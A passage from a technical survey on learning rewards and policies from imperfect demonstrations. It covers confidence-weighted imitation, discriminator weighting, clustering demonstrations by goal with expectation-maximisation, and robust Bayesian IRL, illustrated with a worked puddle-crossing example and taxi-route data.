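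The baseline is another source of error. If it consists of people who mostly avoid puddles, with 18 dry runs and 2 wet ones, the coefficient shrinks to −0.75, because it measures how much more the demonstrators avoid puddles than the baseline group does. A baseline of random behaviour causes a different problem in longer tasks, where expert runs can differ so much from random ones that the classifier separates them perfectly. The likelihood then keeps rising as the coefficients grow, so their final size depends on the penalty for large coefficients rather than on the demonstrators.

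When two features always occur together, the penalty for large coefficients determines how the weight is divided between them. Suppose the wet route is always muddy, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights, −2.94. A light penalty on squared coefficients splits this sum evenly into −1.47 for water and −1.47 for mud, while a penalty on absolute values is the same for every way of dividing it. With the even split, a robot that meets a clean puddle accepts a detour of about 15 metres instead of 29, and no test in the original yard would reveal the problem. One run through a patch of mud with no water would determine the split, but if that run were bad, it would make both weights wrong.

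In practice, classifiers are often used as rewards. The survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) describes two methods. The first trains a classifier to distinguish the final images of successful runs from those of failed runs. The second trains a classifier to distinguish a demonstrator's data from unlabelled runs, uses its output to assign rewards to all the data, and then trains a policy on the data with these rewards. The classifier in these systems is usually a neural network that takes images as input, so it has no coefficients that correspond to named features.

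### Confidence from a few labelled examples

A quality classifier needs some evidence of what good behaviour looks like. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019), this evidence is a confidence score r(x), the probability that a state-action pair x came from an optimal policy. Wu and colleagues argue that scoring is cheaper than demonstrating, since basketball fans can judge play that they could never produce themselves. If a share η of the data is good, Bayes' rule gives

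p_good(x) = r(x) p(x) / η,

so weighting every pair by r(x)/η turns the mixed data into a sample of good behaviour.

In the yard with 19 dry runs and 6 wet ones, all the dry runs and one of the wet runs are honest. A labeller who cannot tell the wet runs apart should give each dry run a confidence of 1 and each wet run 1/6. The weighted counts are then 19 and 1, and the fitted puddle weight returns to −2.94. This keeps the honest wet run's share of the evidence without the labeller having to identify that run. But any bias in the labels also biases the reward. Giving each wet run a confidence of 1/2 produces a weight of ln(3/19) = −1.85, and giving each 0 sends the weight to minus infinity.

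Wu and colleagues assumed that labels exist for only part of the data, and trained a classifier g to predict the rest. With full labels, it would minimise the average of r ℓ(g) + (1 − r) ℓ(−g), where ℓ(g) is the penalty for failing to call a pair good and ℓ(−g) the penalty for failing to call it bad. They rewrote this as

R(g) = E_labelled[r(ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)) + (1 − β) ℓ(−g)] + E_unlabelled[β ℓ(−g)].

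The β terms cancel on average because both sets come from the same source. Including them helps because the unlabelled set is larger, which reduces the random error in part of the estimate. Wu and colleagues set β to the unlabelled share of the data, which was 0.8 in their experiments.

Wu and colleagues then use the scores in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the learner earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for a demonstration. They tried two versions. The first, 2IWIL, predicts the missing scores and then weights each demonstrated pair by r/η. The second, IC-GAIL, doesn't predict scores. It reconstructs the bad part of the data by weighting the labelled pairs by 1 − r, mixes this with the learner's behaviour, and trains the learner until the mixture matches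 the whole dataset, which can happen only if the learner's behaviour equals the good part.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five walking, running and swimming tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. One optimal policy and two half-trained ones each supplied a third of the data, and a fifth of the pairs had confidence scores. The number of labelled pairs ranged from 500 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, to 4 for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Both methods beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin, and also beat a version that used only the labelled pairs with the same weighting. IC-GAIL learned more slowly but reached near-optimal behaviour on four of the five tasks. The gain was smallest on Walker2d, where the labelled pairs alone brought the learner only a fifth of the way from random to optimal behaviour. The researchers suspect that the Walker2d labels contained too little information.

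A classifier that the researchers had already trained on the demonstrations supplied all the scores, rather than a person, so the method mostly had to reproduce the scores of a similar model. Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the scores on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, and found both methods fairly robust. This is because the objective is linear in r, so errors that average zero cancel out. A shared bias, such as rating fast movements too highly, does not cancel, and this is the more likely fault in a human labeller.

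Few datasets come with confidence scores. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had none for its comparison with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, so it used each demonstrator's normalised true reward instead. A simulator can provide that reward, but the designer of a real robot would have little need to infer the reward if they already had it.

### A trusted set and a large unlabelled one

Some methods estimate confidence without labels, but *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that their scores are likely to become biased towards the suboptimal demonstrations when these are the majority. A small set of trusted demonstrations prevents this by defining which behaviour is good. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) combines such a set, D_E, with a large unlabelled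 set, D_O, that could be mostly bad. Its method, discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC), trains only on recorded data, without running the policy.

The obvious approach is to train a discriminator d that outputs 1 for trusted data and 0 for unlabelled data. But this penalises every good run in the unlabelled set, and a flexible network can give all of them a score of 0. Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for this. If a share η of the unlabelled data is good, then subtracting η times the trusted set's loss from the unlabelled set's loss leaves an estimate of the loss on bad data alone:

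min_d η E_{D_E}[−log d] + E_{D_O}[−log(1 − d)] − η E_{D_E}[−log(1 − d)].

Suppose the trusted set contains only dry runs, and the unlabelled set has 19 dry runs and 21 wet ones, with all the wet ones bad. The uncorrected discriminator gives dry runs a score of 1/(1 + 19/40) = 0.68. With η = 19/40, the last two terms cancel for dry runs and their score rises to 1, while wet runs still score 0.

The designer has to supply η but usually does not know it. A guess of 0.2 lowers the score of a dry run to 0.42. A guess that is too high is worse, because the loss can then fall without limit as the score approaches 1. With a flexible network, this can happen even when η is right. Wu and colleagues' estimated loss turned negative in early experiments, and they fixed this by keeping part of the estimate from falling below zero. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) used a similar safeguard when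 it applied the idea to GAIL, where a learner's own runs become a mixture of good and bad as the learner improves. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) instead trains one discriminator to pick out clearly bad data, then a second to separate the trusted data from that bad data. Its results were not sensitive to the assumed share.

DWBC uses d to set cloning weights. An unlabelled pair gets a weight of 1/(1 − d), and a trusted pair gets c − η/(d(1 − d)), where c is a constant the designer chooses. Xu and colleagues derived these weights from a worst-case argument in which the policy tries to make the discriminator's task as hard as possible. They keep d between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weight of an unlabelled pair lies between 1.1 and 10. DWBC therefore never excludes an unlabelled pair completely, and the worst one counts at least a ninth as much as the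 best.

The table shows some of the results, scored so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert. In the first three rows, the trusted set was a single expert run, and nine more expert runs were hidden among 1,000 random ones. The Pen task, in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, had 10 trusted expert runs and another 90 hidden among 1,000 poor ones. The last two rows used data of many quality levels, and the trusted set was a tenth of the best runs.

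| Task | Cloning the trusted runs | Cloning all the data | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random data | 24.2 | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| Walker2d, random data | 45.8 | 0.4 | 90.1 |
| Ant, random data | 11.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 |
| Pen, poor data | 40.5 | 13.2 | 93.4 |
| HalfCheetah, many levels | 14.9 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| Walker2d, many levels | 25.9 | 43.9 | 49.5 |

DWBC had the best score, or tied for it, on 21 of the 24 tasks that mixed expert runs with random or otherwise very poor ones. It came first on only 5 of the 12 tasks with data of many quality levels, where a method that learns a reward before training the policy often beat it. The second result is probably a better guide to human data, where few demonstrations are either perfect or random. However, DWBC trained in 1 hour 44 minutes, compared with 8 hours 40 minutes for the reward-learning method and 52 minutes for plain cloning.

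A very small trusted set can also make the discriminator hard to train. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, found that training was slow and unstable when the discriminator had to separate a few expert demonstrations from a million other samples. Their method, RAIL, uses two cloned policies and a simple density model of the states to estimate how common each state-action pair is in the expert data (p_E) and in the rest (p_S). It then pulls the discriminator's output d towards p_E/(p_E + p_S), strongly at first and less as training goes on. The cloning weight is d/(1 − d), which equals p_E/p_S for a perfect discriminator.

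With strong noise added to Hopper's state, RAIL scored 62.2, compared with 10.5 for plain cloning and 53.7 for a method that generates corrective data from a learned model. Without noise, all the methods scored about 95. These comparisons didn't include DWBC, so they show that weighted extra data help a robot recover from disturbances, but not that RAIL's weights are better than DWBC's. Yoon and Seo also found that broad data, even from random policies, helped more than near-expert data that covered fewer situations, so a filter that kept only the best runs would have removed some of the most useful data.

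### Learning who demonstrated instead of how well

A discriminator may separate its two sets by something other than quality. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the trusted set contains the ends of expert runs, and the unlabelled set contains the beginnings of expert runs and bad runs. The easiest way to separate these sets is by location, so the discriminator gives low scores to good and bad beginnings alike. DWBC gives the discriminator an extra input, the probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded action. This helps if the policy already predicts expert actions at the beginnings of runs, but a policy trained on the ends may not.

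Even a perfect discriminator measures only likeness to the trusted set. If all the trusted runs in the yard pass to the left of the puddle, a run that passes on the right and stays just as dry gets almost no weight. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that this wastes many good demonstrations. It proposes weighting each action by its advantage, meaning how much more reward it earns than the current policy's behaviour would. Advantage is closer to what a designer wants to know, but it is harder to estimate because the true reward is unknown and the program has to learn the comparison from the same data.

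Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, raise the related objection that giving a noisy sample a low weight discards whatever was right in it. Their method, which uses no trusted set, flags the half of the states and the half of the actions that look most unusual, then repairs them with diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise. One model reconstructs a state from its action, and another reconstructs an action from its state. Chen and colleagues report better results than existing methods on robot arms, hands and walking robots. The approach suits sensor errors and jittery motors, where there is a correct action to recover from the noise. But if someone drives through the puddle on purpose to wash the wheels, repairing the run would replace that person's goal with the majority's.

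Pan, Lu and colleagues (*Imitating the Imperfect*, 2026) deliberately use the demonstrator's identity. They assume that demonstrator i produces a share ηᵢ of pairs from an optimal policy common to all demonstrators and the rest from a common suboptimal one. They first train a classifier to predict who produced each pair, then use the shares to convert its output into a quality score. Suppose Ann acts optimally 90% of the time and Ben 30%, and they supply equal amounts of data. A pair that only the optimal policy could produce comes from Ann with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and a pair that only the suboptimal policy could produce comes from her with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. A probability between these two values indicates a pair of intermediate quality.

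The shares are unknown, so the program begins with random guesses. It trains the classifier, sets each ηᵢ to the fraction of that person's pairs with a quality score above 0.5, and repeats both steps. An expert has to judge at least one example, because which of the two policies is the good one can't be determined from the data alone. This is far less labelling than Wu and colleagues needed, but the dataset must record who gave each demonstration. The final policy learns by acting in the environment, with the quality score as its reward, whereas DWBC trains entirely on recorded data.

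Pan and colleagues report that the method beat its baselines on simulated control tasks, both when the shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and when every demonstrator was poor, with shares between 0.05 and 0.15. In both cases it performed nearly as well as methods trained only on the optimal data. Any approach that follows the majority would have learned the suboptimal policy when every demonstrator was poor.

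Converting identity to quality works only if people differ only in how often they act well. If Ann always starts from the east gate and Ben from the west, the classifier can tell them apart by where they start, and the formula treats that difference as one of skill. The wheel-washer is a harder case. Driving through the puddle identifies that person almost perfectly, so the program has to count it as either good or bad driving, when it is good driving for a different purpose.

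## Clustering demonstrations by the goal that explains them

Clustering methods don't assume that everyone shares one goal, so they allow for people like the wheel-washer. They sort the demonstrations into groups, learn separate reward weights for each group, and leave the choice of which groups to keep until afterwards.

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) introduced the version of this clustering that much later work builds on. One of its examples is a train station, where some people buy tickets and walk to their trains while others wait to pick someone up. Such behaviour is easy to record, but the recordings are rarely labelled with each person's goal.

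### Maximum likelihood IRL

To group runs by goal, a program has to compute how probable each run is under a given θ. Maximum entropy IRL assigns a probability to the whole trajectory. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues instead applied the noisily rational model to each action, in a method they called maximum likelihood IRL (MLIRL). The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

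where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′, and π is the same Boltzmann policy as before. Ordinary planning would use the value of the best next action in place of the average over a′. The average changes smoothly with θ, so the program can improve θ by gradient ascent on

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_(s,a)∈τᵢ log π(a | s).

The wᵢ here are demonstration weights.

In one example, the researchers gave MLIRL a single path from a start to a goal on a five-by-five grid. The path crossed no puddles, but it was one of many equally short paths, so the demonstrator may not have cared about puddles. MLIRL still gave puddles a lower weight than dry ground, because the path is more probable if the demonstrator was avoiding them. Under the fitted weights, the path had a probability of 0.17.

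### Assigning runs and refitting weights in turn

If we knew which runs shared a goal, we could fit MLIRL to each group separately. If we knew the reward weights of each group, we could work out which group each run probably came from. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with random guesses for both and alternates between two steps:

1. **Expectation.** Compute the probability zᵢⱼ that run i belongs to cluster j. This is proportional to ρⱼ P(τᵢ | θⱼ), where ρⱼ is the cluster's current share of the data and P(τᵢ | θⱼ) is the product of the action probabilities along the run.
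2. **Maximisation.** Set each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over all runs, and refit each θⱼ by MLIRL with zᵢⱼ as the demonstration weights.

Every run therefore has one demonstration weight per cluster, and these add up to 1.

Suppose each demonstration in the yard now consists of four crossings. People in cluster A step in the puddle on 5% of crossings, which corresponds to the familiar puddle weight of −2.94. People in cluster B do so on 80% of crossings, a weight of ln 4 = +1.39. The current shares are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. For a run with three wet crossings and one dry one, the two products are

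A: 0.8 × 0.05³ × 0.95 = 0.000095
B: 0.2 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.02048

so the run belongs to B with probability 0.02048 / (0.02048 + 0.000095) = 0.995. The table gives the same calculation for every possible run, with an invented dataset of 20 runs.

| Wet crossings out of four | Probability of cluster B | Runs in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 2 |
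| 4 | 0.9999 | 2 |

The maximisation step then counts the crossings, weighting each by these probabilities. Cluster B's wet rate rises to 86% and its puddle weight to +1.79, while cluster A's wet rate falls to 4.6% and its puddle weight to −3.03. Further rounds change these numbers only slightly. A single fit to all 80 crossings, 17 of them wet, would have given a puddle weight of −1.31. With one unit of reward equal to ten metres of walking, as before, a robot with that weight would walk up to 13 metres to stay dry, whereas people in cluster A would walk up to 30 and people in cluster B would rather get wet.

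The clusters also help estimate the reward of a newcomer who has given only one demonstration. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the probability that the demonstration belongs to each cluster, then average the clusters' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. For someone with two wet crossings out of four, the original weights give 0.26 × (−2.94) + 0.74 × 1.39 = +0.26, a slight preference for the puddle.

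### Why one crossing per run is not enough

This clustering would not work if each demonstration contained only one crossing, as in the earlier yard examples. The two clusters together predict that 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of crossings are wet. No amount of single-crossing data could distinguish them from a single group of people who each get wet 20% of the time, or from a mixture in which 80% of people never get wet and 20% always do, because both alternatives predict the same data.

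Repeated crossings can distinguish two clusters from a single group, because they show whether wet crossings come from the same people. If everyone got wet 20% of the time, only 2.7% of four-crossing runs would have three or more wet crossings. With the two clusters, 16% would. Two clusters have three unknowns (two wet rates and one share), and runs with c crossings give only c independent frequencies, so separating the clusters takes at least three crossings per run. Five clusters have nine unknowns and would need nine crossings. Runs that involve many different features can be shorter because they provide more information.

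The same problem arises with real robots. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) estimated how many distinct ways of acting a dataset contains. On recordings of a robot picking up tissue in one of two ways, the estimate came close to two only when it covered a long enough stretch of future actions.

### Tests on grids and a simulated highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first compared MLIRL with six other methods on data from a single expert, so this test did not measure clustering. The world was a 16×16 grid divided into 16 square regions, each with its own reward weight, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. MLIRL earned the most reward once it had 30 or more trajectories. Maximum entropy IRL did comparatively badly, which the researchers attributed to the short trajectories of at most 60 steps.

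The clustering test used a five-by-five grid with puddles. One simulated expert avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and supplied five runs, while another ignored them and supplied seven. With the number of clusters, K, set to five, EM found two distinct policies, and the other three clusters duplicated them. EM assigned the clear-cut runs correctly, but it gave one ambiguous run by the puddle-ignoring expert a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert. This was an easy case, with only 12 runs and two sharply different goals.

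In the harder highway test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles: avoiding both collisions and the roadside, avoiding only collisions, hitting every car while staying on the road, and hitting every car whether or not it meant leaving the road. The program clustered these runs, then received a new run that avoided only collisions and had to drive the same way. With MLIRL or maximum entropy IRL inside the EM loop, it did much better than a learner that pooled all the data, and better than one that used only the new run.

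*Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), a doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, reports a similar test with 12 runs and K = 5, measuring how much value each learned policy lost compared with the right one. The loss was 0.32 when clustering with MLIRL, 0.44 when clustering with a form of maximum entropy IRL, and 1.45 with pooled data. But four of the seven clustered methods lost more than pooling did, with losses from 1.50 to 1.78, though the one at 1.50 varied so much between runs that it was effectively level with pooling. A likely reason is that the expectation step relies on the probability of each run, and these four methods do not choose θ to make the runs probable. Clustering with a poorly suited IRL method can therefore be worse than not clustering.

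### Letting the data set the number of clusters

A designer rarely knows how many goals a dataset contains. Rajasekaran and colleagues let the number grow using a Chinese restaurant process, named after the image of customers who tend to join crowded tables but sometimes start a new one. If n other runs already have clusters, and cluster k holds nₖ of them, the prior probabilities for the next run are

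P(join cluster k) = nₖ / (n + α), P(start a new cluster) = α / (n + α).

The program multiplies these by the run's probability under each cluster, as in the expectation step. Suppose cluster A is the only cluster so far, with 19 runs, and α is 3. A run with three wet crossings has a probability of 0.00012 under A. Its average probability is 0.05 under a new cluster whose wet rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It therefore has a 98.5% chance of starting a new cluster. A run with one wet crossing still has a 16% chance, so even ordinary runs keep producing unnecessary clusters.

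Each extra cluster adds another IRL problem to solve. To reduce computation, Rajasekaran and colleagues randomly reassign each run to a cluster according to the run's cluster probabilities, which tends to eliminate unlikely clusters. They also take a single gradient step on each θ per round instead of solving every IRL problem completely. On an 8×8 grid with three reward functions, their method found the right number of clusters in 7 iterations on average, compared with 13 for an earlier Bayesian method.

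They also simulated 25 runs by an aggressive driver, who cut in front of other cars, and 25 by an evasive one, who kept away from them. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL learned a compromise that matched neither driver. EM with K fixed at two, the correct number, often put all 50 runs into one cluster and learned the same compromise. The growing version avoided this because it created new clusters early in the process. Values of α between 3 and 10 gave similar results. Lower values tended to get stuck, and much higher ones converged slowly.

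### Clustering the features first

Random starting guesses are a weakness of EM because it climbs to the nearest peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) get a better starting guess by computing the feature total φ(τ) of every run, grouping these totals with a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, and fitting reward weights to each group. EM then starts from these weights. In the yard, the clustering would put the runs with zero or one wet crossing in one group and those with three or four in the other, so EM would change almost nothing.

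Snoswell and colleagues proved that such a starting point is close to a solution if most demonstrations in each group are typical of that group and the groups are far enough apart in feature space. They tested the method on a grid world where each demonstrator preferred to travel over one of three kinds of terrain, with 100 demonstrations and 100 repetitions. The clustering error is 0 when the clusters match the true groups perfectly, and the reward error measures the value lost by using the learned rewards.

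| Starting point | EM iterations | Seconds | Clustering error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Feature clusters | 3.4 | 33 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True groups given | – | – | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Both starting points led to nearly the same likelihood on new demonstrations, even though random starts produced much worse rewards. So a designer with real data, who can measure the likelihood but not the reward error, could easily accept a bad solution.

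On taxi routes from Porto, where the road network had nearly 300,000 segments, the feature-based start cut training from 198 to 68 minutes. The speedup depended on fitting the initial weights by maximum likelihood. Using each group's average features as the initial weights needed less computation at the start, but training took 243 minutes, longer than with a random start. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to driving styles that overlapped too much to meet the conditions of their proof.

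### Clustering behaviour without rewards

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) completely separates grouping demonstrations from learning rewards. Its method, CoMI-IRL, trains a neural network to turn each run into a vector, so that segments of the same run are close together and different runs are further apart. It then links each run to its nearest neighbours and finds tightly connected groups, without needing the number of groups in advance. Finally, it applies ordinary single-goal IRL to each group.

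They compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and rewards together and needs a value of K and a few labelled runs. The data were 100 simulated robot runs from each of three or six expert policies. The scores below measure agreement with the true grouping, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Method | Reacher (6 policies) | Pusher (6) | Walker2d (3) | Hopper (3) | HalfCheetah (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
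| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| CoMI-IRL | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Results were much worse with the wrong K. If K was too small, runs from the surplus policies contaminated the rewards learned for the others, and if it was too large, the method split groups that belonged together. Pusher and Hopper were easy cases, since plain k-means on the raw data also scored 1.00 there when it had the right K.

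On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to one of six targets, CoMI-IRL found 12 groups, two for each target, because the six policies had reached the targets with the elbow bent either way. Whether this split is an error depends on what the rewards are for. The true reward depended only on the fingertip's position, but each learned reward also penalised the other elbow position. Individually, the learned rewards were further from the true reward than those of Ess-InfoGAIL with K = 6 (0.71 against 0.62, where 0 is a perfect match). Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54.

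*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) stays closer to the original EM loop. It learns a policy for each cluster with a method that can handle continuous states, such as those in tutoring software logs. The IRL methods that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used would not scale to such states.

### When the goal changes during a run

All these methods assume that a person pursues one goal throughout a run. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet let the goal change during a run, with a probability that can depend on circumstances such as speed. They applied their method to 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination. It learned one reward for driving directly to the destination and another for making a detour along particular roads, and showed where a driver switched between them.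 EM clustering of whole trips learned two rewards for driving directly and none for the detour.

The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also assigns goals step by step, using a network that predicts the current goal from the recorded context. Given that context, the goals at different steps are independent, so the expectation step needs only one evaluation per step and goal. Assigning goals by step suggests discarding only the bad part of a run and keeping the rest. For example, someone crossing the yard may demonstrate the first fifty metres well and then cut carelessly across the last ten.

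### Dropping the small clusters

A designer can use clustering to filter outliers by keeping the large clusters and discarding the small ones. In the yard, dropping cluster B gives each run a demonstration weight equal to its probability of belonging to A. Runs with three or four wet crossings then have almost no weight, but those with a single wet crossing keep 96% of theirs, so the puddle weight stays finite.

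Rajasekaran and colleagues generated 25 aggressive and 25 evasive runs in a more realistic driving simulator. They expected two clusters but got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 runs. The two large clusters matched the two styles, and they describe the other ten runs as inconsistent with the rest. They call learning only from the consistent runs a very important application. But all 50 runs came from the same two controllers, and none was meant to be bad driving. The researchers do not test whether removing the ten runs improved the learned rewards.

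The right size threshold also depends on how many clusters the method produces. With 12 clusters on Reacher, the average cluster held about 8% of the runs, so a rule that dropped every cluster below 10% could have discarded most of a dataset made up entirely of expert runs. Duplicate clusters, like the three copies in the puddle grid, can also make a common goal look like several rare ones. A designer should therefore merge clusters with nearly identical reward weights before measuring their size.

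A fixed K creates the opposite risk, because every run must be assigned to a cluster. Someone who steers at random will most often get wet on two crossings out of four. In the table above, such a run belongs to cluster B with probability 0.74, although it fits neither cluster well. *Weakly Supervised Discovery of Motion Styles for Compositional Robot Control* (2026) avoids this when sorting short stretches of recorded movement into styles by labeling a stretch −1 if no style has enough support for it. This catches isolated oddities but misses a bad habit that several people share, because the habit forms its own cluster.

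Different starting guesses can lead to different exclusions. If two clusters start with identical reward weights, both explain every run equally well, so refitting gives them identical weights again and they never separate. Nguyen and colleagues tried 20 random starts and kept the one that scored best on EM's objective. This helps avoid poor local maxima, but the terrain experiment showed that solutions with nearly equal likelihoods can group the runs quite differently. Comparing which runs end up in small clusters across several starts would at least show which exclusions depend on the starting guess.

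Even a stable small cluster may contain good demonstrations. In the Porto data, 85% to 90% of drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits. Other groups favoured the eastern suburbs or roads other than highways, and nothing suggests that they drove badly. As with the wheel-washer, whether to drop them depends on what the designer wants to learn. A cluster can also form because its members pursue the same goal less carefully, or because they respond to something missing from the feature list.

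Merging the styles can be worse than dropping one. In the tissue-picking experiment, a policy that averaged the two ways of grasping never succeeded.

Like other methods that follow the majority, the size rule fails when most people share a bad habit, because it discards the careful minority. The highway test had a similar problem, since two of its four driving styles involved hitting every car. EM can separate those drivers from the others, but the likelihood can't be used to tell which group is bad.

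Pan and colleagues needed an expert to settle the same question for their two policies. Clustering reduces this work because a reviewer can look at one typical run from each cluster instead of every run. For Rajasekaran and colleagues' simulator data, that would have meant reviewing five runs instead of 50. The reviewer still has to recognise the goal behind a run, and a single trip through the puddle looks much the same whether the driver was lazy or washing the wheels.

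## Detecting unreliable taxi routes while learning road costs

A demonstration steered at random does not belong in any cluster, because no goal explains it. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) handles such demonstrations by assuming that all demonstrators share one goal and estimating how closely each demonstration follows it.

Zheng and colleagues use taxi driving as their main example. Most drivers know the roads and take efficient routes, but new drivers misjudge some roads, and a few dishonest drivers make detours to raise the fare. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern sparse noise, meaning that most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. They wanted to learn the cost of every road segment without letting those few trips distort the estimates.

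### A hidden reliability for each demonstration

The method extends Bayesian IRL, which starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it with each demonstration. The update uses the noisily rational model with α in place of the rationality parameter β, so the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(α Q(s, a)).

Earlier Bayesian IRL used one fixed α for all the data, and the experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggest that guessing it slightly too low does less harm than guessing too high. Zheng and colleagues gave each action its own hidden α between 0 (random) and 1 (fully reliable) and estimated it from the data. In a variant for spotting bad trips, all the actions in a trip share one α.

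Suppose a driver reaches a junction where one road is better than the other by 3 units of value, and takes the worse one. The probability of this choice is 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047 if the driver's reliability α is 1, and 1/(1 + e^0.3) = 0.43 if α is 0.1, so the mistake is nine times as likely at the lower reliability. The probabilities of taking the better road are 0.95 and 0.57, so that choice is only 1.7 times as likely at the higher reliability. One wrong choice at such a junction is therefore stronger evidence about a driver's reliability than one correct choice.

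The reliability α also controls how much the choice affects the learned costs. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the value gap is α times the probability of the road not taken. For the wrong turn, the magnitude of this derivative is 0.95 when α is 1 and 0.06 when α is 0.1. Lowering α therefore reduces the choice's influence, as lowering a demonstration weight w would, but it also makes the driver's choices more random under the model.

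### Why the prior needs a long tail

If α were completely free, the fit could explain away any inconvenient action by lowering its reliability. The prior has to keep most values of α near 1 but let a few fall close to 0. Zheng and colleagues found no well-known distribution between 0 and 1 with this shape, so they defined

α = exp(−γ²),

where γ can be any real number (and has nothing to do with the discount). A γ of 0 means full reliability, a γ of 1 gives α = 0.37, and a γ of 2 gives α = 0.02. They then gave γ a Laplace prior,

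p(γ) = (b/2) exp(−b|γ|),

which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. They set b² to 1.5, so b is about 1.22. (The paper prints b² instead of b in this density, but its later formulas require b.)

For comparison, they tried a Gaussian prior with the same height at zero. An α of 0.1 corresponds to a γ of 1.52, where the Laplace density is 16% of its peak and the Gaussian density is 7%. Multiplying each by the factor of nine from the wrong turn gives 1.4 and 0.6. After a single wrong turn, an α of 0.1 is therefore more plausible than full reliability (an α of 1) under the Laplace prior, but less plausible under the Gaussian.

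The next table gives the average α after a driver has made one or more choices at junctions with a value gap of 3, assuming the choices share one α.

| Choices observed | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| One right | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Five right | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| One wrong | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Five wrong | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The two priors give nearly the same reliability for the driver who makes five correct turns. For the driver who makes five wrong turns, the Gaussian prior gives a reliability three times as high as the other prior does, because it assigns almost no probability to very large values of γ.

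Including hidden reliabilities can change the learned road costs considerably. Averaged over the Laplace prior, a value gap of 3 leads 19% of drivers to take the worse road. From that 19%, Bayesian IRL with α fixed at 1 infers a gap of only about 1.5, whereas the version with hidden reliabilities infers 3. The larger estimate is right if a few careless drivers made the wrong turns. If all drivers have only a mild preference for the better road, 1.5 is right and the version with hidden reliabilities doubles the gap. Several choices by the same driver can distinguish these cases, but one choice per driver cannot, just as one crossing per run could not separate two clusters.

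The logarithm of the Laplace density is −b|γ| plus a constant, so the prior penalises the absolute value of γ. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same kind of penalty when learning rewards from people's comparisons. It gives each comparison its own error term and penalises the sum of the error terms' absolute values, which tends to make most of them zero.

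### Alternating between reliabilities and road costs

The program needs the road costs to judge the drivers, and needs to know which drivers to trust to learn the costs. It uses expectation-maximisation, as the clustering methods did, but with a hidden reliability in place of a hidden cluster:

1. **Expectation.** Keep the current costs fixed, compute Q, and estimate the distribution of α for each action or run.
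2. **Maximisation.** Keep those distributions fixed and re-estimate the costs, so that demonstrations with a low α have little influence.

The program repeats both steps until the costs stop changing. In the second step, it takes a random walk through possible reward functions, spending more time on those that fit better, and averages the ones it visits.

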